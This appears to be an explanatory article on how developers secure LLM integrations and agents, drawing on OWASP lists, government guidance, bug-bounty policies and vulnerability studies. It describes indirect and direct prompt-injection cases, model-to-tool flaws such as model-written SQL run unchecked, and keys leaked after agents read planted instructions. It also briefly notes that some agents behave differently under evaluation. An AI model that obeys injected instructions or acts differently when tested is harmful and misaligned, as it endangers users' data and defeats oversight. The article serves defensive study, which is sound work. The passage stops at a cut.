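# How developers secure LLM integrations: the evidence from vulnerability disclosures

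## What is an LLM integration, and what are its developers advised to do?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and predicts what text should follow. An LLM integration is software that sends input to an LLM and uses its output, in a product or an internal system. Examples include a search box that summarises documents and a help desk that drafts replies to customers. In some integrations, called agents, the model also chooses actions and carries them out, often over several steps. An agent acts through tools, which are functions the model can call, such as a database query, a shell, a browser or an email sender.

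Most organisations that build LLM integrations are downstream developers, meaning they build on a model that someone else trained. They often also use an agent framework, a library or platform such as LangChain or Langflow that supplies the connecting code. The operator, who installs, configures and runs the finished system, may be separate from both the developer and the model provider. A safeguard that the model provider recommends therefore has an effect only if the developer builds it in and the operator leaves it on.

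### One request through a customer-service agent

Take an online shop whose agent answers customers' emails. The agent can look up and change orders in a database, issue refunds and send replies. A customer writes that a parcel arrived broken and asks for a refund.

The application first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will receive. The prompt contains the developer's standing instructions (the shop's rules, the refund limit), descriptions of the available tools, and the customer's email, which is the first place where a stranger's text enters the system. Each message in the prompt has a role, and Microsoft's developer guidance ranks the roles by trust. The system message, which holds the standing instructions, ranks highest and must never contain untrusted input. User messages count as untrusted.

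The application then retrieves documents that may help, such as the returns policy, the order record and earlier correspondence. Outsiders wrote the correspondence, and the order record may include delivery notes that the customer typed. Developers can easily overlook this second entry point for outsiders' text because the documents come from the shop's own database.

Next the model returns text. Part of it may be a reply to the customer, and part may be a request in a fixed format to call a tool, such as the refund function with an order number and an amount. The request has no effect until the application's code reads and executes it, using the application's own database password and email account. A model-to-tool flaw is a vulnerability in which model output is executed without adequate checks. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes tools as connections to the programming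 interfaces of other systems, and where an old system has no such interface, the model can operate its screens as a person would.

The tool's result goes back into the prompt, and the model picks the next step. That result is a third entry point because a compromised tool can return instructions along with data. After a few rounds, the customer receives an email and an employee sees a summary in a browser. Displaying the summary also gives the model's output some power to act, because the employee's browser will run that output if the page treats it as web code.

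OpenAI's security engineers analyse such a system by looking for a source, which is any way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context (OpenAI, *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, 2026). An attacker needs both, and the shop's agent has several of each. The agent also has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating with the outside. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in a June 2025 post, which is listed in his *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). An ordinary customer-service agent needs all three properties to do its job.

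### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms by who the attacker is. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the conversation. In indirect injection, the attacker controls third-party content that the model reads while working for someone else.

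In the shop, an email can carry either kind of injection. If a customer emails the agent to persuade it to reveal other people's orders, the injection is direct. If the email sits in the archive until the shop's manager asks the agent to summarize the month's complaints, the injection is indirect. The attacker has no access to the manager's session, but the attacker's instructions are now in the same prompt as the manager's. Indirect injection is the harder case because the user has done nothing wrong and may not notice anything.

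*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, argues that an LLM has no place for the kind of barrier that prevents SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database code into a form field and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database engine treats whatever arrives later only as data. An LLM receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next. The standing instructions, the customer's email and the order record are all part of that sequence. Role labels are also tokens in the sequence, and a model follows them only as far as it has been trained to.

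Researchers are working on ways to detect injection attempts, to train models to prefer genuine instructions, and to mark which parts of a prompt are data. David C objects that all of these try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security writing, a confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. Developers can fix that kind of flaw, but he argues that with an LLM they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, an LLM may be the wrong component.

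OpenAI's figures are fairly consistent with this. It reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. It also describes an email attack, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked in half of its test runs. Even a high refusal rate gives little protection against an attacker who can send another email.

A framework could supply parameterised queries once for everybody. David C recalls that SQL injection peaked around 2010, and that it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults. No equivalent default exists for prompt injection, so the shop's developer has to protect it through decisions about its own tools, data and permissions.

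### Where the advice comes from

The best-known community guidance comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks. It issued a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026, but most research on disclosed vulnerabilities still uses the 2025 categories. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) briefly defines those categories. The table paraphrases its definitions and adds the 2026 ranks reported by SC Media.

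| Category (2025 edition) | Meaning | Rank 2025 | Rank 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour beyond the intended controls | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The system exposes confidential, personal or proprietary data | 2 | 2 |
| Supply chain | Compromised models, data, tools or software dependencies | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with training or embedding data to alter behaviour | 4 | 5 |
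| Improper output handling | Software uses model output without validation or sanitisation | 5 | 10 |
| Excessive agency | The model has too much autonomy or permission, and harmful actions follow | 6 | 3 |
| System prompt leakage | Standing instructions that contain sensitive material become visible | 7 | not listed |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical indexes used for retrieval leak data or allow manipulation | 8 | 9 |
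| Misinformation | The model produces false but credible content | 9 | 7 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use exhausts resources or money | 10 | 6 |

The 2026 edition ranks hidden context exposure eighth. OWASP also checked expert opinion against thousands of recorded incidents, and the two did not always match. Prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams "fight injection hard", so few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but it is also possible that nobody files a public record when an agent obeys a stray email, and the counts cannot show which explanation is correct. Expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency, according to Michael Bargury of the security company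 Zenity, quoted in OWASP's (2026) announcement.

OWASP has a separate list for agents. According to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the list's categories include agent goal hijack, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, and human-agent trust exploitation. In September 2026 OWASP took over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to extend OWASP's guidance towards enforcement while an agent runs.

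Government advice on LLMs has become more detailed since 2023. In August of that year, David C (2023) told organisations to treat an LLM like a product still in beta, which they might not allow to make transactions on a customer's behalf. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. That guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), covers the design, development, deployment and operation of agents. The design advice is mainly for developers, the development advice is for developers and vendors, and the deployment and operation advice is for vendors and operators.

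### The recommended safeguards

The eleven safeguards below come from these lists, the agencies' guidance and the model providers' own advice. The order implies no ranking.

1. **Least privilege.** The agent gets only the tools, data and permissions that its task requires. OWASP advises developers to minimise the number of tools, the functions of each tool and the permissions behind it. David C endorses a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. An agent reading a customer's email could then open that customer's orders and no one else's. For agents OWASP adds "least agency", which Aikido, a security vendor, summarises as granting the minimum autonomy needed for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege caps the damage, but it cannot prevent misuse of a permission the job needs. An agent that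 may issue refunds may issue a wrong one.

2. **Authentication and authorisation.** Software verifies who is asking and whether that party may do what it asks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want every agent to have its own cryptographic identity, and want systems to check permission at each request. They illustrate the alternative with an imagined support agent much like the shop's. Its owner adds a third-party scheduling component and grants access once, at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, exploits the stored permission and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checks at each request would block that reuse. They do little about a fooled agent making a request that it is entitled to make.

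3. **Checks on model output.** Microsoft classes the model's own messages as untrusted, so code should validate them before they reach a query, a file, a shell or a web page. On this side of the model the old cure still works: the database tool can run a parameterised query and pass in the model's output purely as data. A well-formed request for the wrong customer's record will still pass.

4. **Sandboxing.** A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what running code can read, change or contact. If the shop's agent writes and runs a script to analyse orders, a sandbox keeps a malicious script away from the rest of the server. The agencies also advise separating high-risk agents from one another and denying agents write access to logs. Isolation does not cover the tools that deliberately reach outside, and the shop's email sender is one of those.

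5. **Limits on outbound connections.** Stolen data has to leave by some route, and OWASP recommends restricting the model's access to networks, internal services and programming interfaces. ChatGPT has a more selective version. When it detects that information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, it either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer. OpenAI cautions that its link checks do not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. Nor can the shop close the channel through which it answers customers.

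6. **Human approval.** A person confirms an action before the software carries it out. Microsoft suggests deciding which tools need this by the sensitivity of the data, whether anyone can undo the action, and how much it affects. The agencies add that designers or operators must set those rules, never the agent itself. Approval can stop a disastrous deletion. It works only as well as the approver's understanding of what is on the screen, and OWASP's category of human-agent trust exploitation exists because people come to trust agents too readily.

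7. **Secret handling.** Passwords and access keys stay out of prompts, and short-lived credentials replace permanent ones. The agencies warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations keep static, share among several agents or protect poorly. Good handling stops an attacker from carrying off the key, though a hijacked agent can still use it in place through its tools.

8. **Adversarial testing.** Testers attack the system before real attackers do, and continue after release. OpenAI describes an automated version for the agent in its Atlas browser, which uncovered a new class of injection attacks and prompted the company to ship a newly trained model with stronger surrounding safeguards. Tests find failures and cannot establish that none remain. The agencies are blunt about the state of the art: small changes of wording can alter the results, and some agents behave differently under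 evaluation.

9. **Logging and monitoring.** David C recommends recording enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as every tool call. Attackers usually need several tries, so a run of failed calls may give them away early. Logs mostly help after the event, however, and those of an agent are long and repetitive. When an attacker acts through a trusted agent, the entries look legitimate. Full records of customer emails are also one more store of private data to protect.

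10. **Screening and marking of untrusted input.** Filters look for injected instructions before the model reads them, and markers tell the model which text is data. Both can reduce the number of successful attacks. Neither creates the missing boundary.

11. **Control of third-party components.** Developers keep a registry of trusted components and restrict the agent to approved tools in approved versions. This guards against lookalike tools and careless installation. It is weaker against a trusted component that an attacker later compromises, which the agencies describe as very difficult to detect.

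None of the eleven is enough alone, so all the sources recommend layering them. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) found that user approval, pattern matching on commands and reliance on existing cloud security were each insufficient in commercial agent products.

### Where the sources agree and disagree

There is hardly any dispute about the main principle. OWASP tells developers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its output may reach. David C wants developers to emphasize deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that behaves the same way however persuasive an email is. OpenAI reaches the same conclusion by comparing the agent to a human customer support employee. Employers expect customers to mislead staff occasionally, so they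 cap refunds in software. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a person in the agent's position would be subject to.

The sources disagree more about input filtering (safeguard 10). The joint guidance recommends filters for prompt injection, but claims only that input controls "partially mitigate" common risks. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. OpenAI reports that products which classify incoming text as safe or malicious usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one becomes as hard as recognising a lie. The NCSC co-wrote the joint guidance five months after publishing David C's warning, so the two documents probably differ only in emphasis. But a developer who read only the joint guidance could trust a filter more than the NCSC's own specialist does.

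The agencies also suggest using a second agent to validate new tasks against policy before the first one acts. But by David C's reasoning, the second agent can be confused as easily as the first, so it should only supplement fixed limits in code.

The sources also differ over how far better models will help. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever properly fix prompt injection. OpenAI calls it a long-term challenge and likens it to the scams that target people, but expects that a maximally intelligent model could resist social engineering better than a human agent. It adds that using such a model will not always be feasible or affordable. Even if OpenAI is right, a shop that picks a cheaper model for routine email will not get this benefit.

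The advice differs most on which jobs to give an agent. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad access to sensitive data. OpenAI sells agents that read email and browse the web for users, and it advises on how to do such work safely. Read strictly, the agencies' rule excludes the shop's agent, which handles names, addresses and money. Developers who build one anyway are going against the most cautious official advice, and they depend even more on the safeguards in the list.

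## What can vulnerability disclosures show about developers' practice?

Outsiders can rarely check which of these safeguards a developer has applied, because most companies keep their code and internal tests private. But someone who finds a security flaw usually reports it to the developer, and part of that exchange may later become public. Much of the evidence about LLM integrations consists of such disclosures, which are an unrepresentative sample.

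### From discovery to advisory

Suppose a researcher discovers that an open-source agent framework runs whatever database command the model writes. She reports this privately to the project's maintainers so that attackers don't learn of the flaw before a fix exists. The maintainers try to reproduce the problem and either accept or dispute it. If they accept it, they release a new version that fixes it. They may also publish an advisory, a notice that lists the affected versions and the fix. The flaw may receive a CVE, a unique public identifier. After a set period, called the disclosure window, the researcher can publish the details. Operators remain exposed until they install the new version.

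Many vulnerability reports stall partway through the disclosure process. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for a programme in which its Claude models search open-source software for flaws. Most of the software is conventional, such as encryption libraries and operating systems, so the proportions of reports reaching each stage may differ for LLM integrations, although the stages are the same.

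| Stage, to 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a candidate flaw | 37,966 |
| External security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it as valid | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched the flaw | 629 |

Only about one in eight reported flaws had a patch. That share should grow, because patches take time. Some of the reports may also be false alarms, since 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside firm's review. The findings had 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub Security Advisories, or 733 identifiers in total. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and some released a fix without one. A researcher who counted only identifiers would therefore miss most of the flaws Anthropic reported. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, identifiers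 also appear late, because the company lists one only after the disclosure window has closed and the assigning authority has published the record.

### What CVE, CWE and CVSS record

A CVE record gives a flaw an identifier and a brief description. For example, CVE-2024-23751 describes a component of the agent framework LlamaIndex that turned users' questions into database commands and ran them unchecked. Most records also include a label from the CWE, a catalogue of weakness types such as SQL injection and code injection, and a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10. The score depends on factors such as how easily an attacker can reach the flaw and how much damage would follow, but not on how many people run the software.

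The CWE labels are not always dependable. In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues collected 221 flaws from 50 popular open-source agent projects and meant to sort them by label. They found 58 labels, some of which overlapped. Three, for example, covered variants of path traversal, in which software opens files outside its permitted folder. Some flaws had no label, and one code injection flaw was labelled as missing authorisation. Shen and colleagues instead reclassified all 221 flaws by hand into 14 types.

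A more serious gap for the study of LLM integrations is that GitHub's advisory format has no field for whether a model was involved. Shifat and colleagues had to find their 295 advisories by keyword and then read up on every affected package. Thirty-five of the advisories concerned packages whose main function had nothing to do with LLMs, and the search will have missed any relevant advisory that used none of the keywords. Even a correct CWE label doesn't record the route the malicious input took. Shifat and colleagues describe an advisory for the library spacy-llm that is correctly labelled as code injection, but the label doesn't show that the input travels through a prompt template. The route determines which safeguard was missing. If an attacker's text goes straight to a tool, the developer should have checked the user's input, and if it goes through a model, the developer should have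 checked the model's output.

### Flaws that never reach the record

Some flaws appear only as complaints on a project's public issue page, because developers sometimes fix a reported flaw without publishing a notice. Shen and colleagues therefore searched those pages as well as the CVE database and the projects' own advisories. Their search terms included "security" and "vulnerability", so they could have missed flaws that users filed as ordinary bugs.

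Developers may also deny that a reported behavior is a flaw. A LlamaIndex developer replied to the report behind CVE-2024-23751 that a feature of this kind will always have exploits, that people who build on it must use it safely, and that the project's policy generally makes SQL vulnerabilities ineligible for a bounty or a CVE. The flaw received a CVE anyway, but another project with the same design and policy might have none and would look safer in the database. Shen and colleagues put 52 of their 221 flaws under "no response", which combines reports the developers ignored with reports they disputed. Studies of practice should separate the two, because a developer who disputes a report has at least considered it.

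Hosted products, which run on the vendor's own servers, leave even fewer public traces. When the vendor fixes a flaw on its servers, every customer gets the fix at once without having to check a version number, so the vendor has less reason to publish anything. Outsiders then depend on what whoever found the flaw chooses to disclose. Adir Gruss of Aim Security told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft first tried to fix EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant, in April 2025 and found further related problems in May. Aim waited to publish its research until Microsoft had finished the fix.

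Vendors sometimes also fail to disclose flaws in software that customers have to update themselves. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, the researcher Aonan Guan showed that agents from all three companies could leak access keys after reading instructions planted in code repositories. The companies paid him but issued no CVE or advisory. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had at first dismissed the finding as a known issue. Anthropic raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4, paid $100 and added to the security notes in its documentation. Vulnerability scanners look for CVEs, so they didn't warn customers who had stayed on an older version. The Next Web blames the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws that arise from a model's behaviour. That explains the silence only in part, because vendors can tell customers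 which versions to avoid without a new framework.

Researchers also examine some projects more closely than others. Shen and colleagues chose their 50 projects by GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. Popular projects attract more researchers, and a project that many people examine tends to collect more advisories than an equally flawed one that nobody examines. On Anthropic's list, 13 of the published CVEs belong to the encryption library wolfSSL, which could mean that wolfSSL is badly written, that Claude searched it thoroughly, or that its maintainers are unusually conscientious about requesting CVEs. Limits on submissions distort the counts further. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reports that Apple has capped how many bugs one researcher may submit because it received so many reports of bugs found with AI.

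### What vendors accept and exclude

Researchers are more likely to look for flaws that a vendor has agreed to accept reports about. Vendors list these in a disclosure policy or in the rules of a bug bounty programme, which pays for valid reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the policies of 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI capabilities. They found no reporting channel, not even an email address, at 96 of the companies (36%). Forty per cent paid bounties. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies, although about half of the companies that provide models did.

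The table shows how many times these policies declared an issue in or out of scope. Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce content that its provider has tried to prevent.

| Issue | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

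Piao and colleagues report that prompt injection is in scope in 71% of mentions, but that is 10 out of 14, and the great majority of the 264 vendors don't name it at all. Vendors may still fix flaws that their policies don't mention, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor has done with prompt injection, but a researcher can't know in advance whether they will. She also can't always tell whom to contact, because a flaw in an application may originate in another company's model.

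Vendors that exclude AI issues argue most often that the reports demonstrate no security impact or describe expected behaviour. Others object that testers cannot reproduce the result consistently. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may not be feasible to mitigate fully.

The large companies' own rules follow a similar logic for prompt injection, which they mostly judge by what happens to the victim:

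- Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions as that user, without the user doing anything. If the victim must click on something, the rating falls to important. An older version of Microsoft's bounty rules lists injections that affect only the attacker among the issues that typically earn nothing.
- OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty in March 2026 that covers indirect prompt injection if it causes a harmful action or a leak. The attack must succeed at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, apart from occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk.
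- Google excludes prompt injections from the AI reward programme it launched in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. But it pays for attacks that alter a victim's account or leak sensitive data, and the example that OODA Loop gives, a poisoned calendar event that could open smart shutters, is itself an indirect prompt injection. The likeliest reading is that Google pays for the damage and not for the trick. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, direct complaints about harmful content to the feedback buttons inside Google's products.

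Anthropic has gone further on jailbreaks, offering up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk domains, according to Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025).

Companies can reasonably pay for demonstrated harm, but these rules also affect which flaws appear in the evidence. An injection that works one time in five falls below OpenAI's threshold, although an attacker can repeat it. Microsoft does not count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, although OWASP's 2025 list had a category for leaked system prompts. Shifat and colleagues found no advisories in that category among the 100 they classified, and suggest that reporting practices may be the reason.

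Trends are also hard to interpret because bug bounty rules keep changing. OpenAI used to argue that flaws in models were poorly suited to bounties because nobody can fix them directly. Piao and colleagues counted seven companies that changed their AI rules in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024. A rise in reports over those years could come from worse software or wider eligibility.

Piao and colleagues left out companies that merely install a chatbot on their website, so this research doesn't cover the shop from the previous section. Their preliminary impression is that smaller vendors using off-the-shelf AI haven't yet written policies for AI flaws. Many downstream developers are in that position.

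### Why a count of flaws is not an error rate

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 projects that let a model query a database, 200 fail to check the model's output if developers are careless, and 20 if they are careful. Researchers examine projects chosen at random and publish an advisory for eight of every ten faulty ones they come across.

| | Careless world | Careful world |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with the mistake | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
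| Projects that researchers examine | 50 | 500 |
| Faulty projects among those | 10 | 10 |
| Published advisories | 8 | 8 |
| Advisories per project examined | 16% | 1.6% |

The same set of advisories could result if developers made mistakes ten times as often but researchers examined fewer projects. Anyone who knew how many projects researchers had examined could estimate the true error rate fairly closely, but that number is missing because nobody files an advisory for a project in which they found nothing. For similar reasons, the share of advisories about a flaw does not show how common the flaw is. If half of all advisories concerned unchecked model output, it would not follow that half of developers make that mistake, or even that it is the most common one. It might be the easiest flaw to find, or the one that pays researchers the most to report.

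The missing denominator has to come from studies that begin with a defined group and also record the cases without problems. Piao and colleagues, for example, found that 96 of 264 vendors had no channel. In a repository survey, researchers check each project in a set for a particular safeguard. In a scan, they run an automated test on everything in a marketplace or reachable on a network. The Next Web cites an audit of nearly 4,000 skills (add-on packages for agents) on the ClawHub marketplace, which found that more than a third had at least one flaw and 13.4% had a critical one. Penetration testers examine fewer systems in more depth.

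These methods have their own problems. A survey can show that code for a safeguard exists without showing that it works, and scanners raise false alarms. Companies that pay for a penetration test probably take security more seriously than most.

### Which inferences the record supports

Disclosures are much better evidence of how developers make mistakes than of how often they do so. A single well-documented advisory is enough to show that the developers of a widely used framework made a particular mistake. When the same mistake appears in many unrelated projects, it probably has a common cause, such as a shared design or a risky default.

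Disclosures also show how developers respond to reports. Because reports and fixes are dated, Shen and colleagues could measure how long repairs took, and they could read the arguments of developers who declined to fix a flaw. Their results cover only flaws that became public in popular open-source projects, so they leave out companies that quietly fix a product within a day or ignore a privately emailed report.

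For open-source software, anyone can compare the code before and after a fix and test whether the flaw is still there. Shen and colleagues did this, separating flaws that attackers could still exploit from those that remained dangerous only if the operator configured the software badly. Sometimes a later CVE documents a way around an earlier fix. Outsiders can't test the old version of a hosted product, so they usually have to rely on the vendor's or finder's account.

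Disclosures are weakest as evidence of which safeguards developers adopt. Nobody publishes an advisory when a sandbox contains an attack, so evidence of adoption has to come from the repository surveys.

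## Which mistakes recur in open-source LLM applications and agent frameworks?

Shen and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on recurring mistakes, because they traced each of 221 flaws to the part of the program where it arose. They collected projects from two curated lists and the 100 most-starred results of a GitHub search for "llm agent", then removed any that had fewer than 1,000 stars or were not really agent applications. From the remaining 123, they chose the 50 most popular, including coding assistants, data analysis programs, document search tools and frameworks such as LangChain. They considered attacks by users who send malicious requests and by outsiders who plant malicious content in a web page or file for an agent to read.

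### The commonest flaws and where they arise

The table gives the ten largest of Shen and colleagues' 14 types, with the average CVSS score of each.

| Type | What goes wrong | Flaws | Average CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | The software runs program code that an attacker wrote or influenced | 48 | 9.24 |
| Path traversal | The software opens files outside its permitted folder | 39 | 8.15 |
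| Authentication and authorisation | The software doesn't check who is asking, or what they may do | 35 | 7.50 |
| Server-side request forgery | An attacker makes the server fetch an address of the attacker's choice, often on a private network | 20 | 7.41 |
| Cross-site scripting | A web page runs an attacker's script in someone else's browser | 20 | 6.73 |
| Denial of service | An attacker crashes or overloads the software | 16 | 6.52 |
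| SQL injection | An attacker's text becomes part of a database command | 15 | 8.70 |
| Cross-site request forgery | A hostile page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request | 8 | 7.90 |
| Command injection | An attacker's text becomes part of an operating system command | 7 | 8.32 |
| Exposure of private information | The software reveals sensitive data | 6 | 7.76 |
| Four smaller types | For example, unsafe loading of data and misleading redirects | 7 | 3.10 to 6.77 |

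The three kinds of injection (code, SQL and command) account for 70 of the flaws and have the highest average severity. Of all the flaws in the dataset, 74% are rated high or critical. That figure probably overstates the severity of the typical bug in these projects, because researchers who want recognition or a bounty have little reason to report trivial bugs.

Shen and colleagues attribute the three most common types of mistake to what agents do and how developers build them. Many agents run code to complete a task, which can allow code injection. Agents also handle many files, web pages and databases, and developers lose track of which ones the software should be able to open. Developers work on the main features first and neglect permissions, which weakens authentication and authorisation.

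The user interface contains more flaws than any other location, with 95. In 34 of these, the software let someone take a privileged action without checking that they were allowed to. In another 33, it accepted a file path or similar location from outside without checking where it led. The other 28 were assorted web flaws. A further 25 flaws let a malicious script run when a browser displayed a page, with no model involved. More than half of the dataset therefore consists of mistakes that developers of an ordinary website could have made.

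The tools come next, with 68 flaws. In 15, the software passed a user's input straight to a tool, and in one, the developers had left a cryptographic key in the code. The other 52 are model-to-tool flaws, so unchecked model output is the most common single cause in the dataset.

Shen and colleagues call 82 of the flaws (37.1%) agent-specific, meaning that an attack has to pass through the prompts, the model, or the system that retrieves documents for the model, none of which other software has. These are the 52 model-to-tool flaws, 12 in retrieval, 7 in the code that interprets the model's replies, 5 in prompt handling, 3 in the handling of the model itself, and 3 in which a browser ran a script that the model had written.

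Some flaws classed as agent-specific do not involve the model's behavior. For instance, LangChain has a component that reads a website's list of its own pages and fetches each one for the agent's document collection. The developers did not check whether the listed addresses were on the public internet, so a hostile website could make the component collect pages from the operator's private network. They also did not limit how often one list could refer to another, so a list that referred to itself could keep the component running indefinitely. Of the 82 agent-specific flaws counted above, 63 depend on the model's output. Those 63 make up 29% of the whole dataset.

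### When the model writes the command

CVE-2024-23751, the LlamaIndex flaw for which the developers disputed responsibility, is a clear example of a model-to-tool flaw. LlamaIndex lets people query a database in ordinary English. It inserts the user's question into a prompt template, along with a description of the tables and the database's SQL dialect. The model replies with an SQL command, which LlamaIndex extracts and runs.

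If a sales manager asks for the total sales of each product, the model writes a database command that reads the sales table, and the software runs it. Users write only in English, but their questions go into the same prompt as the developer's instructions. A user who asks the model to delete a table may therefore get a command that deletes it, and the software will run that command too.

The developers trusted the model to write only harmless commands. No code checked whether a command would change data or touch tables the user wasn't allowed to see. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2024-23751* lists five LlamaIndex components with the flaw, in versions up to 0.9.34. OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists its severity as 9.8 out of 10 (*CVE-2024-23751*, 2024).

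Because the model writes the whole command, the developer has to limit what any command can do, for example by connecting through a database account with read-only access to certain tables. A parameterised query would not have solved this, because it requires a command the developer has written in advance.

LlamaIndex later received another CVE for a similar mistake. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports that LlamaIndex ran model-written SQL directly in a SQLite database, and a command could create files on the server. This time the developers put the check in the database, which now blocks dangerous operations but still allows ordinary reads.

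The same pattern occurs with other tools. Langroid, another agent framework, has an agent that answers questions about documents and can attach a calculation to its search plan. The software evaluated whatever calculation the model wrote, so an attacker who influenced the model could run commands on the host computer. When the tool fetches web pages, the same pattern leads to server-side request forgery. Developers want the model to be able to write many different commands because that makes these tools useful, but the variety also makes it hard to list which commands to permit.

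### Familiar weaknesses reached by a new route

Shifat and colleagues found no evidence of a new class of weakness in their 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. This seems at first to contradict the findings above. The most common CWE labels were code injection (24 advisories), command injection (22 under one label and 19 under a closely related one) and unsafe deserialisation (22), in which software rebuilds stored data in a way that can run hidden code. Cross-site scripting and path traversal came next, and all of these weaknesses are older than LLMs.

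Two SQL injections in LlamaIndex, CVE-2024-23751 and CVE-2024-11958, help to explain how vulnerabilities can be "agent-specific" yet belong to "no new weakness class". The second is in a component that searches documents stored in a DuckDB database. Its developers pasted the user's search text directly into an SQL command, which could let an attacker take full control of the server. A parameterised query would have prevented this. In both cases untrusted text changed a database command, and the CWE label records that final error, but the text reached the command by different routes. "No new weakness class" therefore refers to the final error, while "agent-specific" refers to the components that an attack passes through.

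The CWE catalogue now has one entry for software that fails to validate a generative model's output. Whether LLM integrations have their own weakness class depends partly on whether the people who label a flaw use that entry or classify it as code injection.

The route also affects how easily developers can find a flaw. Security scanners commonly trace data from where a user enters it to where it could do harm. Shen and colleagues point out that a model in between makes such testing difficult, because the same request can produce different outputs. An older safeguard may still work as the final check. For example, limiting what a database account can do gives the same protection whether a person or a model wrote the command.

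Shifat and colleagues randomly selected 100 of the 260 advisories that concerned LLM software or software often used with it. To describe the route, they labelled these advisories with OWASP's 2025 categories. An advisory could have several labels.

| OWASP category | Advisories, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
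| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |

In the 44 cases labeled as supply chain, the most common accompanying weaknesses were operating system command injection and missing authentication. These are ordinary bugs in packages that other software uses, and the figure should not be read as a count of components that attackers had tampered with. GitHub's database mostly covers packages of this kind, so a high figure for this category was likely from the start.

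Of the 18 advisories that involved prompt injection, 10 also involved improper output handling, 10 involved excessive agency, and seven involved both. In those seven cases, an attacker could influence the prompt, the software did not check the model's output, and the output reached a tool that could do damage. Better output checks or narrower tool permissions would have limited the harm even if the injection succeeded.

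Academic research has concentrated on the beginning of this route. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. Two-thirds concern prompt injection, jailbreaking and other ways of manipulating the model's input. Only 4.7%, about four papers, concern tool misuse, code injection or sandbox escape. Advisories have the opposite bias. A maintainer can release a version that checks the model's output, but no release will stop a model from being manipulated through its input, so a pure prompt injection is less likely to become an advisory.

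### How often the model is a necessary part of the attack

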